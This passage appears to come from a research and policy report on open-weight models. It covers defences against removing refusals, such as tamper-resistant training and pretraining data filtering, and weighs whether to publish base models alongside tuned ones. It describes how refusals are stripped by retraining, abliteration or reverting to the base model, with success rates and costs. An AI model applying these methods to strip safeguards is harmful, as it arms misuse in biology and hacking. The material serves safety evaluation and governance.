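The researchers also required that a model stay useful after tampering. They kept the most harmful configuration that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10 per cent. Without this limit, they could make Qwen3 8B look very harmful, but its score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

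Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In quick checks, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored 0.86 to 0.93, so their size did not protect them.

Of the five defended versions of Llama 3, only two showed any benefit. CRL, which trains the model to separate harmful from harmless activations, reduced the accidental damage caused by retraining on harmless data. Its average harm score after that retraining was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL made no difference against deliberate tampering, after which both models averaged 0.85.

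TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also made the model much worse at MMLU-Pro. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on that benchmark, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and to Qwen3 8B. With four of the defences, the average harm score after deliberate tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the tuned Llama and Qwen3. TAR reduced the harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the tuned Llama and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.1, yet the tampered models still had average harm scores of at least 0.70.

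The defences did better against a weaker threat. When retraining was short and only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful, a carefully tuned version of Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength retraining, neither of the two defences tuned in this way brought any model's harm score below 0.82. Like freezing layers, such a defence may help a company that lets customers retrain its models, but it offers little protection against someone who sets out to remove the refusals.

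TamperBench covers refusal but not safeguards that work by keeping knowledge from a model. It also predates INSEP, the strongest defence against abliteration, so nobody has yet tested INSEP against TamperBench's retraining attacks, which are the broadest set.

### Why one test says little about another

A defence that resists one kind of tampering may fail against a simpler one. Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known methods raised harmful compliance in models defended by TAR and SEAM from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

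Their own defence, ART, has the opposite weakness. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 65 per cent, but retraining succeeded about 77 per cent of the time with or without it. TAR lowered the success rate of retraining to 50 per cent, but abliteration succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Combining the two defences helped, but retraining still succeeded 43 per cent of the time and abliteration 67 per cent.

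Results can vary widely even within one kind of tampering, so testing at only one training speed can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Rosati and colleagues retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. At the slowest speed they tried, the version defended by TAR scored 31 per cent on a biology test after 510 steps, hardly more than the 29 per cent it started with. At the fastest speed, it reached 62 per cent after about 66 steps. Seven other methods lasted between 20 and 63 steps at that speed.

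A claim of tamper resistance is informative only if readers know which kinds of tampering the testers tried and how hard they tried. Casper and colleagues note that developers train existing defences against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against a more varied set might also protect against new ones. They acknowledge, however, that post-training may be fundamentally unable to make some kinds of knowledge inaccessible.

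### An adversary who also has the base model

Researchers rarely test these defences against someone who also holds the undefended base model. INSEP's five attacks and TamperBench's nine each start from a single model. Casper and colleagues list several interventions, including merging models, that researchers have not yet tried as attacks on tamper-resistant training.

This omission can be hard to see in descriptions of the threat. Rosati and colleagues, for example, exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. That is reasonable when pretraining costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone can download a published base model, already pretrained, for free.

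Training a defence into the tuned model doesn't change the base model's weights, which people may have downloaded months earlier. For instance, INSEP can make harmful and harmless requests overlap in the tuned model, but the base model will still separate them as well as before. Similarly, unlearning applied to the tuned model leaves the knowledge in the base model.

The simplest way around such a defence is to ignore the defended model and post-train the base without refusals. TamperBench gives a rough idea of how well this works, because it includes base models. After deliberate tampering, the undefended base and tuned models with seven or eight billion weights had average harm scores of 0.82 to 0.85. The tuned Llama that Hossain and colleagues had defended with TAR averaged 0.79, so someone who had both the base and the defended model would have had little reason to attack the defended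 one.

When a defence reduces a model's capability, the base model becomes even more attractive. The published TAR version of Llama 3 scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended base model scored at least 0.38.

Whether the base or the tuned model is the more dangerous starting point varies by model family. After deliberate tampering, the base version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.84 on average and the tuned version 0.76. In the Llama 3 family, the tuned models usually scored higher. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the tuned models giving better harmful answers, since both versions refused about equally often after tampering.

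These scores measure answers to harmful questions and one exam, so they don't show that a retrained base model matches a developer's assistant at longer or harder work. The earlier experiment with Qwen 3 8B suggests that it often won't, since the retrained base stayed well behind the tuned model at programming. When the base is public, a defence in the tuned weights can protect at most the ability that the developer's post-training added. That may be a lot if the developer spent heavily on post-training, but very little if the model's dangerous abilities come mainly from pretraining.

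A person with both the base and tuned weights could also try to combine them, as Arora and colleagues did when they restored base values in ordinary tuned models. Nobody knows whether a defence such as INSEP would withstand such an edit. INSEP changes the weights through a small add-on, so its changes would be part of the difference between the base and tuned weights, and restoring base values might undo some of them along with the original refusal training.

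Evaluators could fill this gap by also giving testers the base model and reporting what the testers achieve with the base alone, with the defended model alone and with both. If the results with the base alone are as harmful as the others, the defence has not reduced the risk of the release, even if it scores well when tested by itself.

### Rearranging the weights to prevent comparison

Developers could try to make the tuned model's weight file impossible to compare with the base model's, since many different files can describe the same network. For example, a developer can shuffle the neurons in a feed-forward block, provided that each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. The block adds up its neurons' contributions, and their order doesn't affect the sum, so the model's outputs stay the same. But its weights no longer line up with those of the base.

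In the earlier example, post-training changed three weights from (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) to (2.1, 0.2, 0.5). Suppose each weight belongs to a different neuron and the developer publishes the tuned weights in the order third, first, second, as (0.5, 2.1, 0.2). Subtracting the base weights now gives (-1.5, 1.1, -0.3) instead of the true difference, (0.1, -0.8, 0), so the subtraction no longer reveals what post-training changed.

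Researchers have tested this protection for a different purpose, preventing model merging. In merging, someone adds the weight differences of several tuned models to their common base to combine the models' abilities without paying for training. Like restoring base values, merging works only if the weights line up.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, shuffled neurons and rescaled the attention weights in ways that cancel out. The accuracy of merged image classifiers fell from 84 to 7 per cent, and the accuracy of a merged Llama 2 model at recognising emotions in text fell from 97.6 to 21.4 per cent. But when whoever did the merging knew about the protection and had the pretrained weights, the image classifiers recovered to 80 per cent. Setting a tenth of the protected model's weights to zero limited the recovery to 64 per cent and lowered the protected model's own accuracy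 by about one percentage point.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, agreed that shuffling is easy to reverse. They scrambled the attention weights instead, because a much wider range of changes to those weights will leave the model's output unchanged. Merging a protected model cut the merged model's performance by about 95 per cent, and attempts to realign the weights recovered only about 5 per cent.

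*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the public pretrained model is enough to undo both protections almost completely. Without protection, a merged version of Qwen2 7B averaged 49.1 on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming. The shuffling method cut this to 3.1 and the scrambling method to 2.3, and realignment brought the scores back to 48.9 and 49.0.

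The protections fail because tuning changes a model so little. In the models that Guo and colleagues examined, the difference between the tuned and pretrained weights was typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the pretrained weights. A scrambled tuned model is therefore nearly a scrambled copy of its base, and the public base shows what it should look like once unscrambled.

This explanation also suggests that making the difference larger would be a better defence. Guo and colleagues trained models so that their attention weights moved further from the base, then scrambled those weights. After realignment, a merged image classifier reached 27 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent without protection. On their own, the protected models were nearly as accurate as unprotected ones, at 88.1 per cent against 88.8. Nobody has shown that the same training would protect refusals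 in a language model, and it would not stop abliteration.

Rearranging a model's weights does not reliably hide its origin either. *FNF* (2026) shuffled and rescaled the weights of several language models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B. Comparing weights directly can miss a shared origin after such changes, but comparing how the networks function still identified it.

None of these studies tried to remove refusals from a rearranged model. But realignment restored the weights well enough for merging to work almost as usual, so it would probably make other comparisons possible too, including an auditor's. If a model's base is public, rearranging the weights would probably only delay these comparisons.

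## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model

Filtering the pretraining data stops people from bypassing a tuned model's defences by going back to the base model. If a developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training, the base model never learns the subject, so people can't recover that knowledge by restoring the base weights or post-training the base model from scratch.

The filter has to be in place before pretraining, so it does nothing about base models that are already public. It can also fail later if the developer's own post-training teaches the model what the filter kept out.

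### What Deep Ignorance filtered

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. All had the same architecture, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They trained one on the full data and the others on data from which a filter had removed text related to biological threats.

The filter's first stage flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. In the second, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main pretraining text they skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, 8.4 per cent of the total. The filtered models differed only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where a strict filter removed 9.4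 per cent of the documents and a looser one removed 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used exam questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46 per cent on the standard version of this exam by always picking the longest of the four options, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

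In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. But circuit breakers, a post-training defence, lowered scores further.

The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the models were weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the biology exam. They acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

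### How much retraining the filter withstood

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text filtered out of their training data, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly disabled the circuit breakers.

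The unlearning experiments suggested that post-training defences often leave dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas someone who wants that knowledge from a filtered model has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' result also applies directly to base models, because they did not train their filtered models to act as assistants.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would take about ten hours on one data-centre chip and cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money.

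Both groups point out that this assumes the person already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents, which cost over $200,000 to make, including the accompanying tests. They think a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble, because choosing the documents takes expertise. The difficulty of working out what to teach a filtered model may therefore protect it more than the cost of computing does. Nobody has measured how good the text would have to be.

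### When the prompt supplies the information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one twice, once alone and once with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. They had learned reading comprehension from the rest of the pretraining data, so no filter on biology would remove it.

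Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it worse at using such passages, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the models held up when they were retrained and then given the passage along with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That argument is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less convincing for a capable agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

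### Tests since 2025

Later studies support the main finding, but none has tested the method on a language model as large as those leading developers release. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. Unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so filtering out whole documents also discards harmless text. Maiwald and colleagues report that these experiments covered models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and that filtering reduced ability in the removed subject more in the larger models. A second group found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights.

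Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that predict parts of proteins instead of words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights.

Here too, filtering had more effect on larger models, because they learn more from the same data. One test measured the correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results. On viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the data. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

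Even for the largest model, retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing. The difficulty of finding good training material may protect a filtered language model, but it hardly applies here because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

Recovery took more computing in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Their figures give only weak support for this. The largest model needed roughly three to six times as much computing to recover as the next largest, but it also uses about four times as much computing for each token. That difference could explain the whole increase, even if the largest model is no more resistant to relearning.

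Developers may be able to go further than filtering dangerous text out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered data, but regularly added steps that adjusted the weights to make medical text less likely. At one billion weights, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the models worse at predicting the text they were meant to learn, although this trade-off improved as models got larger.

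Teaching false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately wrong biology documents to the last stage of training, which often raised the filtered models' exam scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

Another approach trains a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run then yields two models, so the developer could keep the complete one for trusted users. The public base model would lack the knowledge, as it would after filtering.

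### Facts, skills and dispositions

Filtering should work best on specific facts. If a developer removes every document that mentions where a certain person was born, a model cannot work out the birthplace from other text. But if the developer removes every document containing the calculation 37 × 48, a model that has learned to multiply will still answer 1,776, because it learned the method from other calculations.

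Much dangerous biology consists of precise findings recorded in relatively few documents, which makes it easier to filter out of training data. Finding and exploiting flaws in software draws on general skills, such as reading code, understanding how programs use memory, and testing ideas until one works. A developer cannot filter those skills out and still have a good programming model. Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to keep dangerous knowledge out, because a model rewarded for completing difficult programming tasks can discover techniques it never read about.

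Training on related data can restore part of an ability that filtering removed. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered model, without any of the removed data. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Some of the lost ability was general, while the rest seemed to depend on the missing proteins.

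Filtering seems to work less well on dispositions, such as a readiness to insult people or to comply with harmful requests, than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or compliant, so removing examples does not prevent the behaviour. A model may even need to have seen harmful text to learn to avoid producing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

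Filtering the training data is a poor substitute for refusal training, because a base model trained without dangerous biology may still comply with every request about it. The protection comes from how little dangerous information its answers can contain.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers rarely publish enough to show what their filters achieve. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained in detail what it had removed or how it had checked the results. Some filters do not yet cover specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from a new model's pretraining text, but postpones filters for individual harms until future models.

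In October 2026, Moonshot AI published an unusually direct comparison of two versions of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the released version's training, left it in for the other version, and gave both the same in-house test. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that models taking the test have three attempts to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel.

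| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |

The new model gained 47.7 points over its predecessor. It would have gained 57.2 if the material had not been removed, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement. The test may understate the effect, because scores near 100 per cent leave little room for differences. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model could not solve, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still solved about four in five and so kept most of the skill.

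Moonshot's account of the skill's origin fits the comparison with multiplication. According to Maier, the company had not set out to teach hacking, but the ability rose steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced the increase to security content in its general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks, which probably continued to build much of the same skill.

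Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and the cuts that Maier describes apply to the training after K3's initial pretraining. Anything K3 had already learned about security was therefore still in the weights. Filtering from the start of pretraining was not tested. It might have achieved more, although it would have had the same problem with general programming.

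The example is also the reverse of the usual worry about earlier weights. Someone who went back from K3.1 Pro to Kimi K3 would have a model that is much worse at hacking, because most of the skill came from later training. When post-training supplies the dangerous ability, publishing the model from before that stage gives away less of it than publishing the finished one.

Moonshot's stated aim, reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model incapable of hacking. By that standard the cuts made a difference, because they lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. This reduces marginal risk even though the absolute score remains high. But the scores cover only the model as released and do not show how quickly someone could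 restore the missing 9.5 points by training it on security material.

Kimi K3 is a possible counterexample, since it was strong at general tasks but comparatively weak at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as a US official has alleged. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about advanced hacking. If so, the missing data considerably weakened K3's ability to write exploits. But this explanation is conjecture, and K3.1 Pro's jump to 81 per cent suggests that enough further training can close such a gap.

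### Larger models have more to hide

What a model knows matters more as models grow, because refusals then conceal more dangerous knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this in tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It scored each model by multiplying the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the share of dangerous requests the model complied with. The safety gap is how much this score changes when someone removes the model's refusals.

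Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent at the smallest size to about 85 per cent at the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while the versions with refusals removed complied with up to 95 per cent. If compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the gap is about 0.5 for a model with 55 per cent accuracy and about 0.77 for one with 85 per cent. The measured gap widened with size in both families.

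Tests of the original models would have missed this. They scored below 0.05 at almost every size because they refused to answer, regardless of what they knew. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often even with its safeguards intact.

Retraining models to remove their refusals also made their answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing them by abliteration caused almost no loss, although Dombrowski and colleagues could not run it on the largest Llama.

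The score is a rough proxy. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing but always complies would still score about 0.25. The knowledge questions are also harmless in themselves, and a model that can answer them may not be able to give useful help with a weapon.

In this calculation, refusal training lowers compliance, which tampering can restore for a few dollars. Filtering lowers accuracy instead, and restoring that takes suitable data and much more retraining.

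Meta and Alibaba released these models in 2024, so they are now old. Newer evidence comes from single models rather than a range of sizes. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published an evaluation of Kimi K3 by its AI centre and the UK's AI Security Institute. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

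A model that already helps with hacking before anyone tampers with it would have a small safety gap in that area. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model has little dangerous ability or that its safeguards were not blocking that ability. Evaluators need the score after tampering as well as the gap. If a model already complies, its developer can lower that score only by limiting the model's abilities.

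## Rules and proposals for releasing weights

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US policy on advanced models treats a base model differently from its tuned version. Debates about releasing weights usually start from the facts that nobody can recall weights once they are public and that the risk of a release depends on what people can already download. Both facts apply to base models too.

### Irreversible releases and marginal risk

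A company that runs its own model can withdraw a faulty update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outsiders found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

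A developer cannot recall a base model after publishing its weights, which is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain. It can still publish the model later, although people go without the benefits in the meantime.

If a new model helps an attacker no more than one that is already public, its marginal risk is close to zero, however dangerous both models are.

For a base model, the comparison has to include its tuned version. In the Stanford experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, abliterating the tuned model alone removed nearly all refusals, so the base model added little by this measure.

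Each of the two models may add little risk once the other is public. A developer that assesses each one as if the other were already available could therefore approve both, even if releasing both adds a lot of risk. Assessing them together avoids this mistake.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose a regulator allows the release of any model that scores at most 3 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the highest-scoring model already available. Ten successive releases could raise the highest score by 30 points without any developer breaking the rule.

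Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that marginal risk is hard to interpret unless assessors share a baseline, and that they often struggle to agree on one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the model as released. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, they retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared its performance with that of existing models.

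The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They first made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They also trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

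One biology test, which requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why testing only the released model is not enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the approximate human expert score of 20 per cent.

The table compares the retrained biology model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" capability level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

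| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
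| Average of external tests | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. No version outperformed o3. In simulated networks, every model failed unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

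OpenAI also checked whether filtering the pretraining data had helped. It had given gpt-oss about half as much biology-related text as its closed model o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on the biology tests once both had been trained not to refuse. This filter was much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed every flagged document. The filter is therefore weak evidence that the unpublished base version of gpt-oss would be safe to release.

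### What the test left open

The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss adds. But they also used small training sets and basic tools, and they acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have made gpt-oss more dangerous.

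METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted.

METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the threshold.

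The review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. A biology company, for instance, might extensively retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

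The test also left out the base model, which would probably have been a worse starting point because an attacker would have to repeat the reinforcement learning that gave gpt-oss much of its ability. Wallace and colleagues expected only limited general gains from training gpt-oss further because it had already had so much training. But they did not test what someone could do with both the base model and the tuned one.

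In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Most technical reports for such models did not mention tampering.

OpenAI's cybersecurity results are out of date. The open-weight Kimi K3 has since completed about half of a simulated attack on a company network. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a September report by an American developer, which found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, the American developer of Mythos Preview had considered it too dangerous for general release.

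These tests differ from OpenAI's, so they cannot show how much each release contributed. Still, the change is consistent with a warning from Wallace and colleagues that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous capability without any single release standing out. They recommend judging absolute as well as marginal risk.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on some open releases. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts a provider from this if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

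The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of open models in this category must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

The EU's Code of Practice sets out a voluntary way to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

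The exemption does not distinguish between base and tuned models. The threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training, so a base model will usually fall on the same side of it as its tuned version when pretraining accounts for most of the total. A developer cannot count on avoiding the stricter duties by publishing only the base model.

### American rules and proposals

The American approach is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

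The order does not authorise any requirement for a licence or permit to publish a model. It mentions neither open weights nor the difference between base and tuned models. It also does not specify whether the government should test a model with its safeguards removed, which would give very different results for a model that refuses hacking requests.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China addressed open weights in a joint report in November 2026, but their main concern was Chinese models. The report puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars in computing. That is far more than it costs to abliterate a smaller model, but an organised criminal group could afford it.

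*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the main recommendations of the 12 in the report. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building up American open-weight models, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would record what a product contains. These proposals distinguish models by country of origin, not by stage of training.

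The committees worry that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model until nobody knows where it came from. A bill of materials could be more useful if it named the base model, because an inspector could then compare the two models' weights to check what the company had declared.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Trump administration has considered making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Neither proposal would make tampering harder, and safeguards can be removed from American open-weight models in the same way as from Chinese ones.

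A rule that singled out base models would have to define them, which is hard because some base models were trained on instruction data or refuse most harmful requests. A developer could also evade the rule by adding a little post-training and calling the result tuned. A rule based on what people can do with the published files would avoid this problem.

### Benefits of open weights

Open weights let people use and adapt models that they could not afford to train. Bengio and colleagues give minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as examples of what models can be adapted for. Users can also run a model on their own machines, so a hospital does not have to send patients' data to another company.

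Competition is another benefit. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), even the chairs of the House committees acknowledge that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also spread power beyond a few companies and countries, because more people can study, govern and improve the technology. A government or business that holds a copy of the weights does not depend on a foreign supplier that might raise its prices or withdraw the service.

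Much safety research also depends on open weights. Arditi and colleagues needed access to activations to find the refusal direction, and so did the researchers who later built defences against abliteration. Network defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own systems. Zhang questions whether this makes up for the help attackers get, since an attacker needs only one successful exploit and early surveys of experts suggest AI may favour attackers in the short term.

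These benefits are hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and relied on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. Ordinary software may be a poor guide to AI, but a lack of measurements does not mean the benefits are small.

Most of these benefits come from tuned models, which far more people download, but some users of base models build things that many others use. Ai2 made its own assistant from a Llama base model, and the researchers who adapted Llama 2 to Traditional Chinese needed both the base and tuned versions. Outsiders can also use a base model to audit its developer's post-training.

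### Publishing or withholding the base model

The case for publishing both the base and tuned models is strongest when people can easily remove the tuned model's safeguards. Withholding the base model then prevents little misuse and deprives researchers and smaller developers of a useful model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this description.

The case for withholding the base model is stronger when the base would let people avoid a safeguard that withstands tampering, or get knowledge that the tuned model has unlearned. Future research may also find better ways to combine the base and tuned weights, and a developer could not then withdraw a base it had already released.

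Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. It is therefore little comfort that few people have the skill to use both models themselves, and assessors should consider what the most capable likely attacker could do with the base model.

Withholding weights also works only if the developer can keep them secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Other developers can also undermine the decision by publishing base models of similar ability. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

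### Delaying or restricting access

A developer could publish the tuned model first and decide later whether to release the base. In the meantime, it could see how people tamper with the tuned model and assess whether the base would help them. If the base turned out to help them little, researchers would have received it some months later than necessary.

A delay can also reduce the marginal risk of a release, because other developers may publish comparable models in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. But the total risk still rises if every developer waits for another to release first and then treats its own release as harmless.

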